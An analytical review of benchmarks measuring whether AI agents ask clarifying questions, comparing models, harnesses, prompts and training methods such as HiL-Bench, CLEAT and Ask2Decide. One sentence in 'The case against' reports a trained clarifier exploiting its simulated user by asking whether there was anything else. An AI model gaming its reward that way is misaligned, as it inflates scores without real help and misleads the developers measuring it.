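The test exaggerates this contrast. Annotators revised any question that at least two of three capable models could answer by searching alone, so better searching could raise scores only a little. GPT-5 scored 13.7 percent, nearly twice GPT-4o's 7.6 percent. The results also stop in 2025, and the best scores on HiL-Bench, where success also depends on asking clarifying questions, rose steeply during 2026.

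Eight of the models ran in all three conditions, which makes it possible to calculate their gains. This table lists them by their full-information ceiling:

| Model | Search only | With questions | Gain (points) | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.8% | 7.6% | −0.2 | 40.9% |
| Kimi K2 | 7.5% | 6.5% | −1.0 | 53.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.3% | 7.5% | 0.2 | 59.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 6.7% | 7.1% | 0.4 | 64.8% |
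| DeepSeek V3.1 | 8.3% | 11.7% | 3.4 | 65.3% |
| GPT-5 | 9.5% | 13.7% | 4.2 | 67.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.3% | 10.3% | 3.0 | 70.0% |
| OpenAI o3 | 8.8% | 10.0% | 1.2 | 71.5% |

Models that performed better when given all the facts tended to gain more from asking questions, with a correlation of 0.65. The formula predicts this when no model can guess the answer, because the gain then depends mainly on what a model can do once it has the facts. GPT-5 recovered the largest share of the performance it lost to missing details, but that share was only 7 percent, and the standard deviation between its repeated runs was 2.6 points.

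GPT-5 spent 31 percent of its turns on questions. When Deng and colleagues required it to ask at least eight questions, its score on a sample of 50 items rose from 20 to 40 percent. Under a similar requirement, Claude Sonnet 4 improved slightly and GPT-4o mini got worse, so the strongest of the three models benefited most from extra questions.

In FinInteract, requiring the same model, GPT-5, to ask four questions had the opposite effect, cutting its score from 20.2 to 1.5 percent. Wang and colleagues explain that the forced questions used up the model's limited turns without leading to an answer. The subject may also matter, because almost any fact about an unknown sport narrows the search a little, while a question about a company's accounts helps only if it concerns the right distinction.

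### Spotting an ambiguity and asking about it well

A model may gain little from clarifying questions because it asks too rarely or because it asks poor questions. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) measures these two problems separately. Its DiscoBench test has 211 research tasks, mostly in Chinese, each with one to three ambiguous steps. At each step, the agent can search, ask or answer, and a simulated user gives it a clue if it asks a well-aimed question.

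The spotting score in this table is an F1 score like Ask-F1. It is higher when an agent asks about the ambiguous steps and lower when it asks about clear ones. The next column gives the share of the agent's questions that got it past the step. In the last condition, the prompt included a reminder to watch for ambiguity and ask when necessary.

| Model | Tasks solved | Spotting score | Questions that led to progress | Change with a reminder (points) |
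|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 43.1% | 61.9% | 89.2% | 7.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.8% | 64.5% | 82.2% | 12.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.8% | 48.9% | 88.3% | −0.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 35.5% | 48.6% | 82.3% | 3.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 29.4% | 42.4% | 83.8% | 5.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 28.4% | 44.2% | 86.2% | 10.0 |
| MiMo v2.5 Pro | 24.2% | 47.2% | 75.0% | 4.2 |
| Hunyuan 3.0 | 16.1% | 40.0% | 78.3% | 8.1 |
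| MiniMax M2.7 | 16.1% | 39.6% | 60.7% | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 12.3% | 16.0% | 89.5% | 2.3 |

The share of tasks solved correlates more strongly with the spotting score (0.85) than with the quality of the questions (0.46). Tao and colleagues conclude that spotting an ambiguity and asking about it well are distinct capabilities. Their main example is Qwen3.6-Max, which asked only 0.07 questions per task, but almost 90 percent of them worked. That is only about 15 questions, too few to prove much, but when the reminder raised its rate to 0.42 questions per task, 85 percent still worked. MiniMax M2.7 asked more often in both conditions, and no more than two thirds of its questions worked.

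The Decoder's *AI search agents don't fail at searching* describes the problem as a failure to ask the right questions. But for every model except MiniMax, at least three quarters of the questions led to progress, so the bigger problem for most of these models was asking too seldom. Weaker models also had trouble with the search itself. When the researchers removed the ambiguities, Gemini solved 81.0 percent of the tasks, while Hunyuan solved 45.5 percent and MiniMax 42.9 percent.

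The main experiment has no condition in which agents can search but not ask, so it doesn't measure how much asking helps. The closest substitute is the effect of the reminder, which made every model ask more. It raised the share of tasks solved by an average of 5.1 percentage points, but the effect had little to do with ability. Gemini gained 12.3 points and Claude Opus 4.7 lost 0.9, although their scores without the reminder were only one point apart.

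Tao and colleagues also compared results on individual steps. Agents that searched and then asked passed 93.4 percent of the ambiguous steps, compared with 56.5 percent for agents that guessed without much searching. The difference was smallest for Gemini, at 29.5 percentage points, and largest for Hunyuan, at 42.5. Gemini's was small because it guessed best, getting 66.7 percent of its guesses right. This fits the idea that a question adds less for a model that can infer more, although the other seven models show no clear trend.

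Agents that searched repeatedly and then guessed passed 51.9 percent of the steps, slightly fewer than agents that guessed early. Tao and colleagues believe these agents had noticed several candidates and should have asked. That may be true, but harder steps also prompt more searching, so the lower pass rate doesn't show that the extra searches did harm. The figures for questions have the same problem, because each agent chose where to ask.

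### Newer models on web tasks

Li and colleagues tested more recent models in PersonaCUABench, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. All nine models met fewer of a task's requirements when simulated users reworded the instructions. The models lost between 28 and 45 percent of their original scores, with GPT-6 Astra losing 36 percent and Opus 5.5 losing 31 percent.

Models with higher original scores tended to lose more points (a correlation of 0.60), but the percentage they lost was nearly unrelated to their original score (0.14). The result for the five customer-service agents was similar. A stronger model has more points to regain by understanding its user, but those points are about the same share of its original score.

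The models rarely tried to regain those points by asking questions. They could ask up to five questions per run but averaged about one every five runs, and only a quarter of their questions concerned something the user had left out.

Better questions could have prevented only some of the drops in score. Of the runs that scored lower than with the original wording, 17 percent lost points solely because the user hadn't mentioned something. The share was 23 percent for simulated retirees and 6 percent for simulated experts, who omitted less. How much an agent gains from asking therefore depends on its user as well as its capability.

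### What else differs between weak and strong models

A stronger model can look better at asking questions than it is because it solves more tasks when it has complete instructions. Suppose a weak agent solves 10 percent of its tasks when a detail is missing and 20 percent with complete instructions, while a strong agent solves 40 and 80 percent. If asking questions recovers half of each agent's loss, the weak agent gains 5 percentage points and the strong one gains 20. The strong agent's gain is four times as large, even though both are equally good at getting what they need from the user.

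The choice of tasks can also bias a comparison. FinInteract and InteractComp both used GPT-5 to filter out questions that models could answer without asking for clarification. This filtering lowers the baseline scores of the models used as filters, so clarifying questions may appear to help those models more than they help other models.

Developers also give their models different habits of asking questions, and these don't necessarily match the models' ability. In FinInteract, GPT-5-mini asked for more details even when there was no user to reply. In InteractComp, GPT-4o mini asked questions in 74 percent of its turns and GLM-4.5 in less than 1 percent, yet both scored 7.1 percent. The AM-Bench results showed that these habits also depend on the harness.

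Comparing models of similar strength reduces some of these problems but leaves little difference to measure. In LHAW, for example, the five leading models' gains on tool-use tasks were too close to rank.

### Looking for the predicted peak

According to the formula for the value of an answer, the gain from asking should eventually fall as models get better at inferring what the user meant. Few of these models were good enough at inference to test this. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest FinInteract score without questions, 46 percent, and gained nothing from being able to ask. It had room to gain more than 40 points if its score with the intended reading would be close to those of the five models tested that way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is still the best example of a model past the point where asking helps most. It gained nothing from the option to ask on LHAW's coding tasks, though it failed some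 tasks that a good question could probably have helped it complete.

Under the formula, asking can never lower an agent's success, because an agent whose question fails is assumed to fall back on its best guess. But in these studies, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B-A3B often gave no answer at all. Suppose an agent has a reliability of 0.9 and a 0.3 chance of guessing the right reading, so it succeeds 27 percent of the time without asking. If it learns the right reading from its user 40 percent of the time and otherwise guesses as before, it succeeds 52 percent of the time, a gain of 25 points. If it also gives no answer in half of its conversations, its success rate falls to 26 percent and the gain disappears. A new version that always answers would then seem to benefit far more from questions, even if it asked the same ones.

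Asking can also help a model on some questions and harm it on others. After Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to ask about the right kind of ambiguity, it asked for clarification on every question. On 40 questions where the definition of a figure was unclear, its accuracy rose from 15 to 60 percent. One of these concerned Workday's operating income, which grew by 126.8 percent under standard accounting rules and by 26 percent on the company's adjusted measure. On 40 questions where it was unclear which part of a company the user meant, accuracy fell from 32.5 to 22.5 percent, because the trained model got several wrong that the original had answered correctly without asking.

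The researchers then used the trained model's answer only where the original model had asked a clarifying question, and the original model's direct answer everywhere else. Accuracy recovered to 30 percent on the second group but dropped from 60 to 35 percent on the first. The original model had often failed to ask about definitions when it needed to, so its uncertainty did not reliably indicate when a question would help.

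## Effects of prompts, software and training on asking

An agent that seldom asks useful questions may not recognize when it needs help, or it may recognize this and carry on out of habit. Changing its instructions, software or training can help show which explanation is right. If a few added lines of instructions make an agent ask well, it must already have had the ability. Improvement after training is harder to interpret, because training can teach a new skill as well as change a habit.

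An increase in questions doesn't by itself show that a model could already tell when information was missing. In the tests with shortened bug reports, a strongly worded prompt made Llama 3.1 70B ask about twice as often, but it did so whether or not anything was missing.

### Instructions that made agents ask

In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh and colleagues ran tasks from HiL-Bench, whose blockers appear only during the work, in four full-featured harnesses. Claude Code ran Claude Opus 4.7, Codex ran GPT-5.5, Antigravity ran Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenCode ran GLM-5.1. With default settings, the agents asked very few questions, in some cases because the harness strongly discouraged or prevented them after the planning stage.

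The researchers then wrote a guide on when and how to ask, repeated the advice in the agents' standing instructions, and gave Claude Code, Codex and Antigravity an extra tool for asking questions. All the agents asked more and solved more tasks. These three also used the new tool much more effectively than their built-in ones.

Rewording the guide affected Codex and Claude Code very differently. The original guide let an agent skip a question if it could find the answer in the code. When the researchers replaced this exception with a rule that even implicit answers in the code were "not good enough", Claude Code's score rose by 22 percent, which must be a relative improvement because its best score was 15 percent. The change did not improve Codex's score, since Codex was already asking roughly as much as it would under that guide.

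Codex responded instead to direct orders to ask. The researchers combined the strict rule with a command that the agent "MUST ask" and a warning that it would otherwise fail. With this prompt, Codex's pass@3 rose from 7 percent under default settings to 53 percent, and its questions per attempt rose from 0.5 to 4.7. The same wording raised Claude Code's pass@3 only from 3 to 12 percent and added 0.9 questions per attempt.

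However, an extra question per attempt came with a similar gain for both systems, about 11 percentage points for Codex and 10 for Claude Code. The instructions therefore seem to have changed how many questions the agents asked much more than how useful the questions were.

Wording alone may not explain the whole rise, because the customised agents also had the extra tool. The harness made a large difference too. In SWE-Agent, the simpler harness that Trinh and colleagues used for HiL-Bench, GPT-5.5 solved 29 percent of the tasks, so its score was 7, 29 or 53 percent depending on the software and instructions. Opus 4.7 solved 27 percent of all tasks in SWE-Agent, and 15 percent of the coding tasks. Even with the best instructions, Opus 4.7 did no better in Claude Code than it had in SWE-Agent.

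The strict rule also gives the agent a hint about the test. By design, no HiL-Bench file contains the answer to a blocker, so an agent loses nothing there by refusing to infer answers from the code. In an ordinary project, the same rule would make it ask about many things it could look up. Every HiL-Bench task has several gaps, so the experiment can't show how many needless questions these instructions would produce when nothing is missing.

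Even with the best instructions, every agent stayed far below the 80 to 90 percent that agents reach with full information. They still missed many blockers, and Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agents ask good enough questions but don't know when to ask them. The new instructions and tool evidently removed one obstacle for Codex, but the remaining shortfall could be due to habit, limited ability or both.

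### How available information discourages questions

Su and Cardie found that models recognise many ambiguous questions but rarely ask about them. They also tested the models on each trivia question with and without relevant Wikipedia passages. The passages raised average accuracy on ambiguous questions from 46 to 55 percent, but made the models even less likely to ask for clarification.

The passages didn't help models recognise ambiguity either. When Su and Cardie asked models whether a question was ambiguous, the passages mostly made them better at identifying the clear questions. If the models had used the passages to look for several possible answers, they should have become better at spotting ambiguous questions. Su and Cardie suggest that models instead treat a relevant passage as a sign that the question is answerable.

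If so, the same effect applies to agents most of the time, because they nearly always have files or search results to consult. This may help explain why Claude Code asked more when the instructions told it not to rely on the code. The trivia models were much older, though, and had no task to carry out.

Su and Cardie blame training, in which developers reward models for responses that people rate as helpful. If people prefer getting an answer over being asked a question, models learn not to express uncertainty. This explanation is plausible, but their experiment compares models that were already trained and doesn't test the effect of different rewards.

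Habit does not explain all of the researchers' findings. When they compared the kinds of ambiguity that models and people identified in the same questions, models pointed too often to names shared by several people or things, and too rarely to scope, as in "Where did fighting happen in WWI?", where the answer might be a continent, a front or a single battle. An instruction to ask about every ambiguity would not help with ambiguities that the model fails to identify.

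### Changes between model generations

If training taught models not to ask, different training should be able to reverse this. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence of such a change. It tested how well 25 chat models support people's control over their own decisions. One part of the test covers clarifying questions, using 500 messages that each omit something crucial. OpenAI's o3 graded the replies from 0 to 10 and deducted 4 points if a model asked about something other than the most important missing information.

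The average score was 24 percent, and 12 of the older models scored below 10 percent, meaning they almost never asked. The four newest models (GPT-5 with and without extended thinking, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1) scored between 62 and 81 percent. The only older model with a comparable score was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 67 percent.

That exception shows how fragile the behaviour can be. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score dropped with almost any addition to the message, such as a word limit or a request to act as a helpful assistant. Neither addition supplies the missing information or makes its absence harder to notice.

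The jump between generations could reflect greater ability, new training priorities or both. Sturgeon and colleagues doubt that such behaviours follow from capability alone, and another part of their test supports this view. Claude 3.5 models scored about 90 percent for declining to act as a user's partner or close friend, while Claude 4 models scored between 12 and 24 percent. The newer models were surely able to decline, so their developer must have changed something other than capability.

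These scores are weak evidence about agents, because each test is a single message with no tools and no work to interrupt. Every message is also missing information, so a model that always asked would do well. Sturgeon and colleagues advise against treating the results as a leaderboard, partly because some experienced users would rather get an immediate answer based on assumptions.

### A separate component that looks for gaps

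A developer can also change the software so that one component looks for missing information and another writes the code. *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) tests this on incomplete versions of the coding problems in SWE-Bench Verified. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the OpenHands harness, the two components solved 69.4 percent of the problems, compared with 61.2 percent for a single agent doing both tasks. If the test used all 500 problems in the original set, the difference is 41 problems, which is too many to be due to chance.

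Both arrangements used Sonnet 4.5, so the model could evidently find gaps that it overlooked or ignored when it worked as a single agent. Su and Cardie similarly found that models recognised ambiguity much more often when that was their only job. A dedicated component also gives the model extra time and an explicit instruction to search for gaps, and a single agent given both might perform equally well.

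Edwards and Schuster also report that the system asked fewer questions about simple problems and more about complex ones. This matters because a component built only to find gaps could easily find too many.

*CONTRA* (2026) compares several ways of choosing questions on ClarifyCodeBench, another coding test, with at most five questions per task. Agents that decided for themselves whether to ask often missed necessary questions, and so did the method from *Ask or Assume?*. CONTRA's own method collects many possible questions, then filters out those that are unlikely to matter. It achieved the best balance between asking necessary questions and avoiding unnecessary ones with all four models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Like the software that picked the best of ten proposals in Battleship, it makes better use of questions the model can already write.

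### Training with a reward for each question

Trinh and colleagues also tried to train the model itself. They took Qwen3 32B, a much weaker model than those on their leaderboard, and gave it HiL-Bench tasks with this reward:

*0.3 × useful questions − 0.1 × useless questions + share of blockers resolved*

A question counts as useful if it addresses a new blocker, but not if it is irrelevant or repeats one that the model has already resolved. On a task with four blockers, a model that resolves all of them with four questions earns 2.2 points. One that needs ten questions earns 1.6, and one that asks nothing earns 0. The researchers used this formula instead of Ask-F1 because Ask-F1 gives a single score at the end of a task, which reveals little about which questions were good.

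They trained separate versions on database and coding tasks, with 120 training tasks and 30 test tasks in each domain. Precision and recall both improved, producing the 28- and 17-point gains in Ask-F1 mentioned earlier. Pass@3 also rose, even though the reward doesn't depend on whether the model completes the task correctly. This is good evidence that the model had been completing fewer tasks because it left questions unasked.

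Training the model only on databases also improved its questions about code, and vice versa, though less than training in the same domain did. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve, rather than learning rules specific to databases or code.

The model may simply have learned to ask several narrow questions per task, which could explain part of this transfer. This would help in both domains, because every task has three to five blockers and the same simulated user rejects broad questions. Precision rose, so the model didn't just ask more, but narrower wording could raise precision too. A better test would mix in complete tasks, where the model should ask nothing. Each domain also has only 30 test tasks, so a single task changes pass@3 by more than 3 points.

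### Training on what a question adds

HiL-Bench's reward requires a list of the blockers in each task. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how much a question helps the agent that asks it. The researchers stop a conversation and continue it several times in each of two ways. In some runs, the agent first asks the user about a particular detail, such as the budget. In the others, it carries on as it normally would, which may include asking questions. The value of the question is the difference between the average results of the two sets of runs. If the agent succeeds in 70 percent of the runs with the question and 40 percent of the others, the question is worth 30 percentage points.

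The same runs train two models. The agent learns which actions led to good results, and a smaller model, the controller, learns to predict each question's value. On a new task, the trained controller picks the question with the highest predicted value and asks it if that value is above zero.

A question can have negative value because a real agent may misuse the answer, whereas in standard decision theory information never harms an agent that uses it perfectly. A question's value also changes during training, as the agent gets better at using answers and at working without them. When Huang and colleagues fitted the controller to the untrained agent and didn't update it as the agent learned, scores were 1.3 to 6.7 points lower in the six settings they checked.

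They tested the method with Qwen3-4B in ten settings, including these six:

| Setting | Untrained model | Best other method | CLEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 26.7% | 50.5% | 63.7% |
| Judging whether instructions are incomplete | 65.7% | 77.5% | 84.0% |
| Airline service | 23.8% | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Retail service | 20.9% | 30.0% | 32.5% |
| Telecom service | 20.0% | 24.2% | 24.9% |
| Answering requests with missing details | 38.7% | 46.3% | 48.4% |

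CLEAT came first in all ten, but in seven of them it led by less than 3 points, about as much as scores varied between repeated runs. Its large lead in travel planning is the clearest result.

Most of that improvement remained when the researchers removed the controller and let the agent choose its own questions. The agent then scored 59.5 percent in travel planning, 4 points below the full system and 33 points above the untrained model. Unlike the untrained model, it still had a list of possible questions that separate software had prepared. But Huang and colleagues report that the method also did better than other methods that used the same list, so the training seems to have changed the model itself.

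They also trained models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on requests with missing details. Accuracy rose with size, but the 4-billion-parameter model had the highest coverage, the share of requests for which the agent resolved every missing detail. It covered 35 percent of requests and answered 48 percent correctly, so it must have answered at least 13 percent correctly with some details unresolved.

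Huang and colleagues conclude that a model that answers better doesn't necessarily clarify more completely. But the larger model may have needed less clarification. If it can infer some of the missing details, it can give more correct answers while resolving fewer points with the user, as the formula for the value of an answer predicts. Three small models are too few to establish a peak, but the result shows that coverage and accuracy can move in opposite directions.

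### Learning what to ask and when to stop

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* separates choosing what to ask from deciding when to stop. The researchers took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid between 1 and 15 details in each, and rewrote the rest as a short request for an image. Qwen3-8B then questioned a simulated user and wrote a full description. During training, its reward was the share of hidden details it recovered.

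The model had to ask exactly as many questions as there were hidden details, so it could improve only by asking better ones or making better use of the answers. These are the shares of hidden details that it recovered in 78 test cases:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| No questions allowed | 14.8% | 13.6% |
| One question per hidden detail | 27.7% | 78.2% |

Training didn't make the model better at guessing what the user had left out, but its gain from asking the same number of questions rose from about 13 points to 65.

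The trained model did worse when it could decide when to stop asking questions. It asked about two fewer on average than when the number was fixed, although it was allowed up to twice as many. A second version, trained with simulated users who might lose patience, asked nearly five fewer. Depending on the version and the user, the models recovered 7 to 13 points less than with the fixed number. There was no significant difference after adjusting for the number of questions, so the loss probably came from stopping too soon.

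This is weak evidence that stopping is harder to learn, because the training never involved deciding when to stop. It suggests that learning to ask better questions doesn't necessarily teach a model when it has asked enough. Even so, the training had a large indirect effect. When users were impatient and the model was free to stop, the trained model recovered 62 percent of the details. The untrained model recovered about 13 percent, slightly less than it could guess without asking anything.

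Part of the gain per question comes from longer questions. With a fixed number of questions allowed, the trained models used 22 to 37 more words per question than the untrained one, and the answers were 7 to 10 words longer. A reward that limits the number of questions but not their length encourages a model to fit more into each. Users may not find five long questions any easier to read and answer than eight short ones.

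### The case for treating asking as a capability

These experiments give one reason to think that a test of clarifying questions measures a capability, as a test of coding or mathematics does. A model can be good at solving problems and bad at asking about them, which should not happen so easily if asking were merely a by-product of general ability. Qwen3.5-27B solved every logic puzzle when it had all the facts, but picked out the one missing fact less than half the time. In the image study, training greatly improved a model's questions but did not change its guesses.

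Reluctance to ask might explain many of these failures, since new instructions and an extra tool raised Codex's score so much without any training. It doesn't explain the failures on the puzzles, where the model had to name a missing fact and could not decline. It is a more plausible explanation for HiL-Bench, where the full-information score comes from agents that were given the missing facts and so didn't have to find the gaps either.

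Transfer to new tasks also suggests that agents learn to ask better questions. Training on databases improved questions about code, and Huang and colleagues found that their method helped in two games that the agent had not trained on. In one of them, a guessing game called Telepathy, the score rose from 49 to 58 percent. A habit of asking more could transfer too, so the rise in precision on HiL-Bench is important evidence that the questions improved, even if some of the rise comes from learning what the simulated user accepts.

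A useful measure of capability should also predict results. In Trinh and colleagues' scores for ten models on all of HiL-Bench, the share of tasks solved has a correlation of 0.95 with recall, 0.83 with Ask-F1 and −0.10 with precision. Agents that resolve more blockers solve more tasks. The share of their questions that are relevant is almost unrelated to success, though it still matters to the person who has to answer them.

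Some correlation with recall is expected, because a model can't pass a HiL-Bench task without resolving its blockers. A correlation between scores on different tests would be more impressive. Four of the ten models also took DiscoBench, the test of ambiguous research tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best at spotting ambiguities there, followed by Claude Opus 4.7, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6. Their HiL-Bench recall scores follow the same order, except that Opus is 2 points ahead of Gemini. Four models are very few, and general ability could explain the agreement, but the two tests use different tasks, languages and simulated users.

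### The case against

One objection is that a score measuring a stable capability should not rise from 7 to 53 percent because the agent got new instructions and an extra tool. An agent may score low only because a developer told it not to disturb people.

Defenders can answer that ordinary coding scores depend on software too. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of harnesses (the software that runs a model as an agent), lists SWE-Bench Verified scores that range from 52.8 to 63.7 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 64.9 to 72.7 percent for Claude Sonnet 4, depending on the harness. Researchers can control for this by running every model in the same harness. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a test of autonomous agents, does so because a score from a commercial harness "reflects that harness's engineering as well as the model".

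Coding scores differ by 8 to 11 points between harnesses, compared with 46 points for Codex on HiL-Bench. In AM-Bench, the choice of harness changed which model asked more often, so a ranking from one harness might not hold in another. Testing each model with several prompts and reporting its best result would give a fairer estimate of ability, while the result with default settings would reflect what users can expect.

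Scores also depend on the simulated user. An agent that combines its questions does badly on HiL-Bench, for example, but might do well with a real person. Training can make this worse, because a model may learn to exploit the simulation. The customer-service clarifier did this in early trials by asking whether there was anything else.

The best way to answer this objection is to test a trained model with people, as *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* did in 456 sessions with 76 participants. With the trained model, participants got images closer to their targets, answered fewer questions and spent less time. At least some of what the model had learned from a simulated user therefore worked with real ones. However, the participants decided when to stop, so the study tested the model's questions but not its judgment about how many to ask.

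The hardest objection to answer is that every score builds in a preference between asking and guessing. For example, under HiL-Bench's training reward, a useful question on a task with four blockers earns 0.55 points (0.3 for the question and 0.25 for the blocker), and a useless one loses 0.1. A question is then worth asking if it has more than about a 15 percent chance of being useful. If a useless question lost 0.55 points instead, the chance would have to exceed 50 percent. The same model could learn to ask many questions or few depending on the reward, and neither reward is more correct.

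Some systems have an explicit setting for how readily the agent asks. A prompt in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tells the agent to rate from 0 to 1 how much the request leaves open, and to ask whenever the rating reaches a set threshold. A rating of 0.5 means the user probably has a preference they haven't stated. Lowering the threshold makes the agent ask more, even if its judgment of each request stays the same.

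A test can allow for this by including both complete and incomplete tasks and reporting how often an agent asks about each. Some comparisons then have the same result however one weighs missed gaps against needless questions. In the tests with shortened bug reports, Claude Sonnet 4 with the strongly worded prompt asked about 82 percent of the incomplete reports and 3 percent of the complete ones. Claude Haiku 3.5 did worse on both, asking about 34 and 6 percent. The comparison with Llama 3.1 70B, which asked about 94 and 93 percent, depends on the weighting. Llama asked about 12 more of every hundred incomplete reports than Sonnet 4 did, but it also asked needless questions about 90 more of every hundred complete ones. If both kinds of report are equally common, Llama is the better choice only for someone who considers a missed gap more than seven and a half times as bad as a needless question.

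## Studies with people and records of deployed agents

The effect of a needless question depends on the person who has to answer it, and nearly all the results so far come from cooperative simulated users with no other work to interrupt. Even the busy executive in LHAW existed only as a note in the agent's instructions. Real people are slower, terser and less patient, so an agent's questions may help it less in an office than in a test.

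### How people differ from simulated users

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on tau-bench, which tests customer-service agents on 165 airline and retail tasks. Each person played a customer with instructions, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, and everyone dealt with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of the tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models as customers, reaching 77.8 percent with the most helpful ones. That 14-point difference is more than twice the largest gain any customer-service agent got from the trained clarifier.

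The simulated customers made the work easier by volunteering information. One might open with a full name, an email address, an order number and a date, while a real customer would say only that they need help with a return "under Sarah". About 29 percent of people's messages were short, compared with 1 percent of GPT-4o's. Simulated customers who volunteer details can hide the value of questions as well as exaggerate it, because an agent that never asks questions also does better when it is given all the information.

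Making a simulator more realistic is not easy. When Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on their findings, some of GPT-5-mini's behaviour became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a scale of 0 to 100. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) takes another approach, using a simulator that can reply in six ways to imitate less ideal users. Simulators can also make things up, as one did in PersonaCUABench.

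The choice of simulator also affects the results. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on tau-bench's retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0 to 75.9 percent. They then chose 18 tasks on which the agent had succeeded half the time on average with a simulated customer, and had people in four countries play the customer instead. The agent succeeded 45.2 percent of the time with participants in the United States.

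The average understates the errors because they go in both directions and partly cancel out. On tasks that the agent had failed in all five simulated runs, it succeeded 30.8 percent of the time with people, and on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60 percent, it succeeded only 39.0 percent of the time. Some of this difference is expected, because five runs measure a task's difficulty only roughly, and the agent may have failed all five by bad luck. But such luck can't explain why the agent succeeded in 50.6 percent of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 percent with speakers of African American Vernacular English.

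Neither study tested agents without the ability to ask questions, so neither measures the gain from asking. They show that the user can change an agent's score by more than many of the gains reported in this field.

### Ask2Decide: which facts would change the plan

*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, November 2026) introduced Ask2Decide, which combines a study of people with an exact measure of which facts are worth asking about. It has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles, assigning nurses and blending sweets. The agent receives a request and records that are incomplete or out of date. An operator, either a person or a simulation, knows what has changed that day, for example that one vehicle must be back by 10:00.

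Because each task is a mathematical optimisation problem, a program called a solver can find the best plan with and without each hidden fact. A plan's loss is 1 if nobody could carry it out. Otherwise, it is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best one, up to a maximum of 1. The value of a fact is its regret:

*regret = the smallest possible value of max(loss if the fact is false, loss if the fact is true)*

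The solver looks for the plan whose worse case is least bad. If one plan is best either way, the regret is 0, so there is no reason to ask.

The sweets task shows why a fact can be important without being worth asking about. The factory's best possible profit today is $2,800. It would be $3,250 if the price of glucose syrup had not changed, but the best blend would be the same, so an agent loses nothing by not knowing the new price. The new price of maltose does change the best blend, and not knowing it leads to a regret of 0.093.

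For many of the facts that affect the best plan, the researchers added a similar fact that doesn't, called a twin. In a task with two vehicles, the best plan depends on when vehicle 1 returns but not on when vehicle 2 does. An agent that asks about everything will learn both, while one that works out what its plan depends on should learn more of the facts that matter than of their twins. The operator answers only questions about specific objects, so an agent learns nothing by asking "any other constraints?"

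### What people left out

To see how people answer, Tang and colleagues had 19 participants play the operator in 79 sessions covering 22 of the tasks. The planning agent was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. For comparison, it also worked with an ordinary simulated operator, a model given the facts and the rules for answering in a single prompt.

People and the simulated operator differed most clearly after the agent had proposed a wrong plan. People left out the fact needed to correct the plan in 43 percent of their replies, often saying only that it was wrong, compared with 7 percent for the simulated operator.

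People were more helpful than the simulated operator on some measures. The agent's first plan was impossible to carry out in 32.9 percent of sessions with people and 48.5 percent of runs with the simulated operator. There were few enough sessions and runs that chance could explain part of this difference, but people also disclosed slightly more facts per reply, 1.36 against 1.24. The participants were not experts in the tasks, so the software gave them notes, checked each plan for them and offered hints about which note a question concerned. A busy dispatcher without this help might answer less well.

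The researchers used the sessions to build a more realistic operator, CalOp, which writes each reply in three steps:

1. A program draws the type of reply at random, at the rates observed in people. It decides, for instance, whether to accept a plan, reject it or correct it, and how many facts to reveal.
2. A language model picks the notes that the agent's message asks about.
3. A second call to the model writes the reply at the chosen length, imitating real replies from other tasks.

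CalOp left out the correcting fact 48 percent of the time, close to the human rate. Across 11 measures of how people reply, it was on average about half as far from the human results as the ordinary simulator was. This comparison somewhat overstates how closely CalOp matches people, because it includes replies from the participants whose behaviour CalOp copies, and because the researchers developed several versions and this one scored best. All the human replies were to a single agent, and people might respond differently to a more talkative one.

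### Questions about facts that did not matter

Tang and colleagues then tested four models on all 43 tasks with CalOp as the operator. The last two columns show the share of hidden facts each model learned before submitting its first plan.

| Model | Questions per task | First plan impossible to carry out | Learned facts that matter | Learned twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 52% | 41% |
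| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 3% | 0% |

When the models had all the facts at the start, only 5 to 28 percent of their first plans were impossible to carry out. They could therefore solve most of the problems once they knew the facts, but they failed to learn many of those facts by asking. The three models that asked regularly learned 39 to 52 percent of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41 percent of the twins, a difference of only 5 to 11 percentage points. On 17 larger tasks, they learned the twins at least as often as the facts that mattered. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task there and still learned only 37 percent of the facts that mattered.

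The test is harsher than it seems, so this is weaker evidence than it appears to be that the models ask almost indiscriminately. Regret compares the records with today's actual fact, which the agent doesn't know when it decides what to ask. For example, vehicle 2's 10:40 return deadline doesn't change the best plan, but before asking, the agent can't rule out a 9:00 deadline, which might. Since the value of information averages over all possible answers, some of the twins were probably worth asking about at the time.

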